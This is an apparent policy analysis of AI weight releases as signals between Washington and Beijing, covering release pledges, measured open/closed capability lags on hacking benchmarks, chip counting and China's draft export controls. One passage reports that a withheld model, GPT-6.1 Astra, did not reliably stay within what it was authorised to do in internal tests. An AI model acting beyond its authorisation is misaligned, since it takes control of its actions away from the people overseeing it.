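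Traditional confidence-building measures require much less of a state than releasing model weights. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) lists measures for large AI models that were drawn up at a 2023 workshop organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. They include crisis hotlines, accident reports and shared test results, but not the release of weights. The paper notes that states are reluctant to reveal much about their capabilities, and even less willing to limit them without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. It suggests a possible way around this, since developers can share safety research while withholding research that improves performance. However, a rival that fears a monopoly would also want access to some of that performance.

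### Withholding as a signal of caution

A developer can also send a costly signal by withholding a model. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. Its examples include public commitments to test models, which tie hands, and long-term accounting for the chips in data centres, which is an instalment cost. One case study describes how Anthropic delayed the release of its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. CSET treated the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost that made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

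Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company lost its lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. A company that cared only about winning customers would presumably have released Claude as soon as it could, so the delay helps distinguish a careful developer from a reckless one. But it isn't evidence that a state is restrained, because a state seeking a monopoly would want its companies to withhold their models.

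Publishing a model's weights may suggest that a state isn't hoarding AI, but a reckless developer would publish them too. A government can't appear both careful and generous through one decision about one model.

Withholding a model may be a sign of caution, but it can be interpreted in other ways. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, citing the model's hacking abilities, but also published a 244-page account of the model, according to CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Sam Altman, the head of its competitor OpenAI, called the restriction "fear-based marketing", Axios reported. Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that some sceptics suspected Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model. Anthropic says that safety was its only reason.

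If Americans who follow the industry closely couldn't agree on what the decision meant, officials in Beijing had little chance of reading it correctly. CSET warns that not all signals are intentional, and that several signals sent together can contradict each other. Its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* advises governments to consider how and through which channels they reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal it. The 244-page account, for example, gave Beijing a good deal of information about a model that nobody there could download.

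### Release promises that are harder to imitate

Most promises to publish weights, such as Moonshot's for K3, come after the developer has finished the model and knows roughly how good it is. A state seeking a monopoly can safely make promises like this, because it can choose which models they cover.

A state would take a larger risk by promising to release models before it knew what its laboratories would build. It could, for example, pledge that its developers will publish the weights of every system above a certain level of ability within six months of first using it. The pledge would cover any decisive system as well as the ordinary models before it. A restrained state could expect to keep this promise, but a state seeking a monopoly would have to plan to break it once it had the decisive system.

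The pledge constrains a state seeking a monopoly only if the lag before release is shorter than the time the state needs to turn a decisive system into lasting domination. If it needed a year alone with the system, a six-month lag would force it to give up the attempt or break its pledge halfway through, which would leave rivals some time to react. If it needed only three months, it could dominate first and publish afterwards. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

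A short lag reassures rivals but is harder for a restrained state to accept. Its companies lose revenue sooner, and its hospitals and power stations have less time to prepare for attackers who will use the same model. The best head start for defenders in Commey's model was well over a year, which might leave a rival government as frightened as before.

The pledge would also have to cover systems that never reach the market. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described a model "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" that the company intended only for internal use (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). If the six months begin with first internal use, rivals need a way to find out when that was.

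A state seeking a monopoly could also exploit exceptions for safety. Any responsible government would want to delay releasing a model that could help people make biological weapons. But the decisive system would almost certainly be dangerous, so the state could sign the pledge and then invoke the exception for the one model it cared about. The exception would be harder to abuse if someone outside the government had to approve it, or if the state had to give the rival government private access to any model it considered too dangerous to publish.

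A clear deadline also makes silence easier to interpret, because anyone who knows the model exists can see that missing the deadline is a breach.

The state could give itself more to lose from breaking its pledge by adding a deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy them. If the deposit backed a release pledge, the chips would be at risk whenever the state missed a deadline for releasing the weights. Patell and Guest expect the amount to be hard to set, because a deposit that seems enormous today may seem trivial to a country that powerful AI has made far richer. An aggressive state might also take its chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its rival at the same time.

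A change of government would still threaten the pledge. The 2015 Iran nuclear agreement offers a possible model for dealing with this. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Patell and Guest cite this "snapback" as a precedent for penalties that take effect without a new decision. A release pledge could work similarly. Developers would leave encrypted weights with a third country soon after training, and that country would publish the key on the agreed date unless both governments asked it to wait, so new leaders who regretted the promise could not stop the release on their own.

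An automatic release is also more dangerous than an ordinary one, since responding to a flaw found in the final week would require two rival governments to agree quickly. The third country could confirm that it had received a model on time, but not that the model was the state's best. A state seeking a monopoly could therefore deposit its second-best model every six months for years, and its rival would detect this only by finding out what the best one could do.

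## How much stronger are the systems that are not released?

Outsiders can't be sure what a state's best system can do, but researchers have a partial answer. They take the strongest open-weight model and work out how long ago a closed model first matched it. Most estimates from 2026 put this delay, called the release lag, between three and seven months.

The estimates mostly compare Chinese open models with American closed ones, and they include only closed models that outsiders can use or test. They are a fair guide to how far Moonshot trails Anthropic, but a poor guide to the strength of the systems that either country withholds.

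### How researchers measure the lag

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model then available and measured how long it had been since the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better.

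The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It used a generous rule, under which an open model had caught up with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months.

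The choice of rule can change whether Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 counts as having caught up with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5's 150.0 from August 2025 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5 from November 2025. Under the strict rule, it had caught up with GPT-5 but not with Gemini 3 Pro. But each score has a margin of error of several points, so K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro could count as level under the generous rule.

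In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of AI models' hacking ability. The most capable open model it had tested was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June. On short tasks that test one skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On long simulated attacks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for earlier open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro also matched older closed systems in the study, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

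The gap in ability between open and closed models can grow even as the lag in time shrinks. Suppose the best closed model improves by one point a month and the best open model is six months behind, so the gap is six points. If progress then speeds up to three points a month and the lag falls to four months, the gap doubles to 12 points. AISI found that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

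### Kimi K3 against the closed models

AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in July 2026. One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it can earn partial credit. K3 scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the previous best open model, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code they like, while the best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

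The other main test was the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven.

The size of the gap depends on whether one measures progress or completion. K3 got about 60 percent as far through the network as the American models but finished roughly a sixth as often. An attacker usually has to finish, and small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. If one failure ends the attempt, a model that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time will complete 32 steps about 72 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time.

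The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so ordinary customers would get less from them than the scores suggest. The comparison is still about right for a rival government, which worries about what the developer's own government could get. The testers' overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain, because it is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

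K3 was much closer to the frontier on a general measure. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge, and ranked third, as Taboga notes. Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 a month earlier. An official who saw only the index might conclude that China had nearly caught up, and would not know that K3 was still far behind on browser attacks.

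### Why the estimates differ

Most later results have found a longer lag than Epoch's first estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two results from the autumn, one on hacking and one on whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), a personal website, gives a shorter estimate using the Artificial Analysis index.

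| Published | Source | Ability tested | Open model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day since 2023 | 3 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available each day in 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, 7 on long ones |
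| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Visual and spatial reasoning | Open-weight models generally | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The tests in the table differ, so the results don't establish a steadily widening gap. Open models seem to do better on general indexes than on hacking or unusual visual problems.

The measured lag also depends on which days researchers count. The 3.4-month figure compares GLM-5.2, when it was new, with the first closed model to reach the same score. Epoch averages the lag over every day, including days when the best open model has been out for a while. Suppose a new open model appears every three months and always matches a closed model released three months earlier. The lag is three months on release day and grows to six by the time the next open model arrives, so the daily average is four and a half months.

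Public benchmarks probably make open models look closer than they are. Developers can see these tests and tune their models to do well on them, and Epoch suspects that the makers of open models do so more aggressively. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, found that public tests showed much the same trend as private ones but understated the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate, the real lag would be closer to eight months.

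The measured gap may also be larger than the real one. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developer's own service. If a host sets the model up badly, the model's score falls. A government with the weights and good engineers could avoid this problem by running the model itself.

### What a few months could mean

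One way to picture the lag is through the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. As an illustration, suppose this length doubles every four months. A lag of *L* months then makes the leading system's tasks longer by a factor of

2^(*L*/4)

With a four-month lag, the best closed system can do tasks twice as long as the best open model can, and with a seven-month lag, about 3.4 times as long. If the closed system could do tasks that take a person eight hours, the open model could do four-hour tasks with the shorter lag and tasks of a little under two and a half hours with the longer one.

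It is uncertain how quickly the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles. METR, the American research organisation that developed this measure, found in January 2026 that the length had doubled about every three months since 2024, but about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If it doubles every three months, a lag of four to seven months means that the stronger systems can complete tasks 2.5 to 5 times as long. If it doubles every seven months, the tasks are only 1.5 to 2 times as long. The strongest models had reached tasks of 16 hours by the spring of 2026, and METR considers its measurements beyond that length unreliable because its current tests include too few long tasks. The results also come largely from software work and may not carry over to running a military campaign or designing a weapon.

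Even a factor of 5 wouldn't by itself be a decisive strategic advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons. But if each system speeds up work on the next, a seven-month lead today could grow to two years, and this would be hard to predict from past measurements of the lag.

### The systems outsiders cannot test

Epoch acknowledges that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, and that its index covers only models with enough public test results. For example, its table includes an "AI co-mathematician" that Google DeepMind described in May 2026, but lists it as unreleased and without a score.

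A closed model also exists for some time before anyone outside the company can test it. Suppose a company finishes a system in January, uses it internally, and begins selling access in May. In September an open-weight model matches it. Outsiders measure a lag of four months, but the company had the ability for eight months before the public could download it. With the four-month doubling time, the gap in task length reached a factor of 4, while the measured lag suggests a factor of 2. Published estimates of the lag are therefore better read as minimums.

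Most of these studies measure how far Chinese open models trail American closed ones, but an official in Washington also needs to know how far China's published models trail its unpublished ones. Epoch's scores allow a rough comparison for April 2026. A preview version of Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, while Moonshot's open K2.6 scored 151.6. This is decent evidence that the best Chinese model known to outsiders was then one they could download, though it doesn't rule out a better system that had not been disclosed. The comparison may also be out of date, since Alibaba claims that its closed Qwen4-Max beats K3.1 Pro.

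The same comparison is less reassuring for Beijing. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, and Epoch scores it at 140.8. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, which scored 150.0, but did not release its weights. The 9.2-point gap between OpenAI's two models was larger than the average gap of 8 points that Epoch later found between the world's best open and closed models.

### Safety, profit or advantage

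A rival that learns of a withheld system still has to work out why its developer withheld it. The developer might want to prevent harm, earn more money, or help its country stay ahead, and the rival has most to fear from the last of these.

Withholding for profit is the easiest kind to recognise, because the company has to offer the model to customers. Alibaba withheld the weights of its best Qwen 3.6 model, probably for business reasons, but foreigners could still pay to use it and measure its performance. If a company withholds a system to prevent harm or to give its country an advantage, outsiders may have no access to it at all.

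Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known example of a model withheld for safety. Anthropic used it to find long-standing flaws in widely used software, including the security-focused operating system OpenBSD. The company released the model only to selected organisations and later, as Webster describes, made a less capable version for the public. These steps suggest that Anthropic was trying to limit damage. But Webster also notes that the American government could get the model if it wanted to, so Beijing could have seen the same decision as the United States arming itself.

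OpenAI sells access to GPT-6 Astra but withholds some of its abilities from the public. In September 2026 it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full functions. OpenAI presumably loses some sales to security firms as a result, so profit is a weak explanation for the restriction. Anyone who uses the public version to measure the gap between released and unreleased systems would miss the hacking ability that a defence ministry cares about.

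Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. Profit can't easily explain this decision either, since OpenAI gave up the income from a new flagship. A model that strays from its instructions would also make a risky weapon. But OpenAI still has the model and may learn to control it. Public studies of the release lag can't include it.

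American officials have given China more reason to doubt that American companies withhold models only for safety. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Donald Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was ahead and China second, and that "Whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Neither man was explaining why a particular company had withheld a particular model, but Trump described AI as a contest with one winner, and a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that this view also influences which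 models are released.

Who gets access to an unreleased model may be better evidence of why it is withheld than the developer's stated reason. A developer worried about criminals could let vetted experts from a rival country test the model under supervision, with little extra risk of a leak. If it shares the model with its own armed forces and allies but refuses the rival's experts even after everyone has repaired the flaws, safety is harder to believe as the reason for withholding it. The refusal still would not prove that the state is trying to monopolize the capability, because commercial secrecy could also explain it.

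### Equal weights, unequal power

Two states with the same weights may still be far from equal, because a state also needs compute, the chips and data centres that run a model and train the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. Most other governments could download K3 but run only a few copies.

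The United States and China also have unequal computing power. If the United States had two million suitable chips, China would have 100,000, using the DeepSeek founder's figure of five percent. If one copy of K3 needed 20 chips, the United States could run 100,000 copies at once and China 5,000. Searching a large body of software for flaws might then take the United States a day and China 20 days.

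Using more compute to repeat attempts can also make up for some of a model's weakness. K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts. If attempts were independent and each had a 10 percent chance of success, ten of them would give K3 about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, which is roughly the strongest closed models' success rate on a single attempt. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, though. Repetition also helps only with tasks the model can sometimes complete, and K3 did not achieve full control through any of the 41 browser flaws.

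Moonshot's pause in new K3 subscriptions shows that a working service requires much more than weights. K3 was also slow, producing about 33 tokens a second in the tests that Taboga cites, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5. Webster estimates that running the most capable open models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He also points out that Mythos Preview found flaws with the support of a skilled security team and enormous computing resources from Anthropic.

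When a Chinese company publishes a strong model, the United States may be able to do more with it than China can. This should reassure Washington somewhat, whatever Beijing intended. An American release would reassure Beijing less, since the United States could run many more copies of the same model and would have more chips left to train the next one.

American policy treats compute itself as worth withholding. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Even with an American model's weights, Chinese officials could reasonably question whether they had enough chips to run it.

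### What could show that nothing decisive is withheld

A state that wanted to prove it had no hidden decisive system could begin by declaring its strongest systems. Each government might give the other a confidential list of every system above an agreed level of ability, including those that only a developer's own staff use. The rival would then know what to ask about. But a state seeking a monopoly would leave out its decisive system. Even an honest government would have trouble deciding when a half-trained model, or an old model with better software around it, counts as a new system. It might also fear that foreign spies would use the list to choose what to steal.

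Outside evaluation could check what a declared system can do, but it could not find undeclared ones. British and American testers have already run closed models with the safeguards switched off, so developers will evidently allow this for a friendly government. A rival's testers would need the same access, or they would learn only how well the safeguards work. They would also need enough time and skill to bring out the model's full capabilities, and some assurance that the developer had not given them a weakened copy. The developer would worry that the testers were learning how to use the model in an attack.

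A rival could look for undeclared systems by tracking computing power, as Patell and Guest suggest, and one way to do that is to count chips. In principle, inspectors would add up the chips in a country's large data centres and check that the declared training and customer services account for them. This could work because training a leading model takes so much hardware. Epoch speculatively estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible figure for an Nvidia H100, training Grok 4 in three months would take about 160,000 chips, which would be hard to hide.

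But the accounts would have to be very accurate. If a country had a million such chips and inspectors could not account for 10 percent of them, the missing 100,000 could train a model like Grok 4 in about five months. A company that serves millions of customers could also divert part of its capacity to training and report it as ordinary use. To catch this, inspectors would need to see what the chips were doing, which few companies would welcome and few armed forces would allow.

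Better training methods would gradually weaken chip counting too. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher on Epoch's index, but took only about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly 86 times fewer. Under the same assumption, that is fewer than 2,000 chips running for three months. A limit designed to catch Grok 4 would therefore miss K2.5. However, K2.5 was catching up with abilities that others had already reached, and a state trying to build something decisive before anyone else would probably need far more compute. Chip counting is therefore more likely to expose an attempt to pull well ahead than a secret effort to match existing models.

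Together, the measures would cover some of each other's gaps. A state that left a system off its list would also have to account for the chips the system used. It might still be able to hide one unusually efficient project, so a rival could become more confident but not certain.

### The November talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China had an opportunity to begin on this in late 2026. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.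 When he outlined these plans on 10 November, he did not say whether the incident channel was working, VOA reported.

No such exchange appears in the public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese summary included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

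Bessent's main news was that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments may have discussed testing in private, but Bessent had proposed only that they compare methods, which would not have required either side to say what systems it had or to let the other test one.

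## Does a company's release speak for its government?

Washington and Beijing have said little in public about what their best systems can do, so each has to draw conclusions from what the other's companies publish. This creates an attribution problem, because companies choose which models to release, while a rival wants to know what the state intends. An American official reassured by Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 has to work out what part the Chinese government played in the decision.

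### Orders, encouragement, permission and powerlessness

A release would reveal the most about a government's intentions if the government had ordered it. If Beijing told an unwilling company to publish its best model, the company's desire to attract users or investors couldn't explain the release, and Washington could treat it as an act of state. There is no public record of either government giving such an order for a leading model.

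When officials encourage open release, through speeches or subsidies for example, they show that they want models to spread, but not how capable a model they would allow companies to release. A ministry can praise open source for years while its country's models trail the American ones, then change its mind about open release when one of them catches up.

A government that merely permits a release knows about it, could stop it and chooses not to. That choice is some evidence of how officials weigh the model's value and dangers, but outsiders may find it hard to distinguish permission from inattention. If a government has no power to stop a release, a rival learns only about the company and the country's laws, since officials might have preferred to keep the model within the country.

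A release is weaker evidence of a government's intentions when that government reviews few models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies want to publish 100 models in each of two countries. One government seeks a monopoly and blocks 60 percent of the models it reviews, while the other is restrained and blocks 10 percent. If both review every model, 40 models are released in the first country and 90 in the second. A rival that starts with even odds on which government it faces, and then sees one release, should put the chance that it faces the monopoly-seeker at 31 percent. If both governments review only one model in five, 88 and 98 models are released, and the estimate falls only to 47 percent.

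A rival learns more about a government from a company's release if that government reviews models beforehand and can block them. But that power also makes the next release less certain.

### Encouragement from a government that could say no

Chinese policy has mostly relied on encouragement. Beijing has officially promoted open-source AI since 2017, and a State Council plan of August 2025 called for helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. Zheng Xiaolong of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote, in an article quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, that "the government sets the stage, the market operates, and research does the heavy lifting". By this account, companies make the decisions about particular models.

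Beijing can overrule Chinese AI companies, though. In December 2025, Meta signed a deal to buy Manus, a start-up that was founded in China and had moved to Singapore. Manus makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for users. ChinaTalk recounts that a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. If the government can undo a foreign takeover of a company already based abroad, it can presumably stop a start-up in Beijing from releasing its model weights.

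In July 2026, Graham Webster wrote in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* that Beijing could limit open releases but had not, and he inferred that officials were not worried enough about the security risks to block them. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that Beijing wants to share its AI. Officials may have allowed the releases because they thought the models were harmless, and they may think differently about a stronger one.

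*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens its control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. Beijing regulated AI lightly from 2017, cracked down on technology companies from 2020, then relaxed the rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and Chinese companies had to catch up. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence, but the weak economy was still a reason to leave companies alone. This cycle gives some reason to expect that permission to publish will become harder to get as Chinese models improve. However, much of the control the paper describes was ideological, and concerned what Chinese citizens could read or say more than what foreigners could download.

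### Tiered control, from proposal to draft rule

Chinese legal scholars had been working on a compromise between openness and control. At a May 2026 roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property division, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers would only have to file paperwork to publish basic models. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and developers would generally not publish technology that bears on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, including any that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems.

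The Commerce Ministry's meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai became public in early July. The participants discussed limits on closed and open models. Reuters' sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and that it was unclear whether they would take effect. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

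Moonshot published K3's weights about three weeks after that report. Beijing was already considering limits on advanced models, so inattention probably does not explain why it did not stop the release. However, the reports do not name Moonshot among the companies at the meetings, and officials may not have had a rule ready.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies banned or restricted for export. According to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV said that work on the draft had begun in the first half of the year and that officials had consulted leading companies. The July meetings were probably part of this process.

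### What the draft would control

The draft would ban the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The bans would cover technology for generating malicious code that can attack critical infrastructure, and large models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive data category.

For open-weight releases, the most important entry covers the core technology of large models, including the weights, the source code, the architecture, important saved versions from partway through training, and methods for training and running the model efficiently. A company would need a licence to export any of this if the model met one of three thresholds. ChinaTalk checked the first two against Epoch AI's data on 20 October.

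| Threshold | Chinese models that met it in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | No released model. The largest used about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| At least two trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| A place in the global top ten | Depends on the ranking |

Models as large as K3 can stay far below the first threshold because they use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters but activates only about 104 billion per token, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model of this design would need about 160 trillion tokens of training text to reach 10²⁶ operations. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need only about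 six trillion.

The two-trillion-parameter threshold covers these models, but ChinaTalk expects that some developers might design models to stay just below it. Alibaba, by contrast, said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times.

The ranking threshold is the vaguest. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index in July, but K3.1 Pro ranked 13th on Agent Arena, a leaderboard of how well models complete tasks for real users. A ministry that wanted to restrict a strong model could probably find a ranking with that model in the top ten.

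Foreigners could still use restricted models through an app or an API. The American law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the draft does not cover such access, though it does cover deploying a restricted model on infrastructure abroad. A hospital in Brazil could send questions to a model in China without a licence, but the developer would need one to give the hospital a copy.

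### Why first publication matters most

The draft would exempt any AI technology already in the public domain through open-source release or an academic paper. K3's weights have been public since July, so they would be exempt. The exemption would cover only what Moonshot has published, so the company would need a licence to sell K3's unpublished training code to a foreign buyer.

Moonshot's next large model would be in a different position. If the company finishes a three-trillion-parameter model after the rule takes effect, the exemption for public weights won't apply until Moonshot uploads them. Beijing's control over the model therefore depends on how the rule treats the upload.

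Publishing a model's weights might not count as an export. The licence requirement would then have little effect on open models, since a developer could avoid it by uploading the weights.

The Commerce Ministry's own explanation suggests otherwise. According to the text in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), open-sourcing is among the kinds of technology export that would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so companies could basically export as soon as they report. On this reading, Moonshot would report the release and go ahead. But the ministry has not published all the details, and Akin says only that automatic authorization "may be available". Automatic licensing would also apply only to restricted technologies, not banned ones.

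If officials can take a model out of the automatic channel, its developer would need an ordinary licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) describes two steps. Before serious negotiations with a foreign buyer, the exporter applies to local officials, who have 30 business days to decide. After signing a contract, it applies again, and the Commerce Ministry has 15 business days to decide. The two reviews can take about nine weeks in total, while Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after launching the model and planned the same interval for K3.1 Pro. The procedure also assumes a contract with a known buyer, and a public upload has neither, so officials would have to adapt the procedure or treat the mismatch as a reason to refuse.

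How Beijing regulates a model's first publication also determines what a rival can learn from it. If companies can upload models without permission, a release reveals little about Beijing's intentions. If authorization is required but truly automatic, a release shows that officials knew about it, but not that they could have refused. Requiring an ordinary licence would make each release a deliberate state decision and therefore the strongest evidence of the state's intentions, though Beijing would probably approve fewer models. Even then, a licence from the Commerce Ministry would not necessarily show what the armed forces or the top leadership want.

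### What is already in force

The thresholds are still a proposal. Public comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer still described the announcement as a consultation draft. A separate registration rule took effect on 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of it, and the ministry can add cases. The rule also covers exports that were already under way on 16 October.

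It is unclear from the announcement whether companies must register the publication of weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of what companies must register, and an open-weight licence does allow people abroad to use the model. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. Within a week of the announcement, according to the CCTV account, DeepSeek and the Shanghai developer MiniMax had both registered, apparently as a precaution, and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing.

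The rule requires companies to register exports rather than get a licence. The ministry says it wants to know what companies are exporting and to guard against potential risks. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a rule, and reads this one as a way for Beijing to collect data before deciding what to license. At least where companies comply, the rule makes it less plausible to a rival that Beijing did not know about a release.

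K3.1 Pro is the best test so far. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported that Moonshot launched the model on 24 October, eight days after the draft appeared, and promised the weights by 4 November. The model was well above the proposed size limit. TechNode confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Officials had more than a week's public notice of a release that their draft would restrict, and did not stop it.

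That is better evidence of permission than anything Beijing did about K3, but it is still limited. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so much of what an export control might protect was already public. Moonshot had also removed hacking material from the training. As ChinaTalk points out, the exemption for public technology gives companies a reason to publish quickly before the rule is final. Beijing may stop tolerating releases once the consultation ends.

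### What Washington can stop

A Chinese official has even less evidence to judge from. The leading American developers usually keep their best models closed, so, as Transpacifica notes, nobody can observe whether the US government would try to stop their release.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country but did not cover published weights. It used the figure of 10²⁶ training operations that later appeared in the Chinese draft. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before it was due to take effect, and had not replaced it by August 2026, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

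The two countries' exemptions for published weights look alike but could work differently. The American rule would have left developers free to publish. The Chinese draft seems to treat the first upload as an export, even if a licence for it is automatic.

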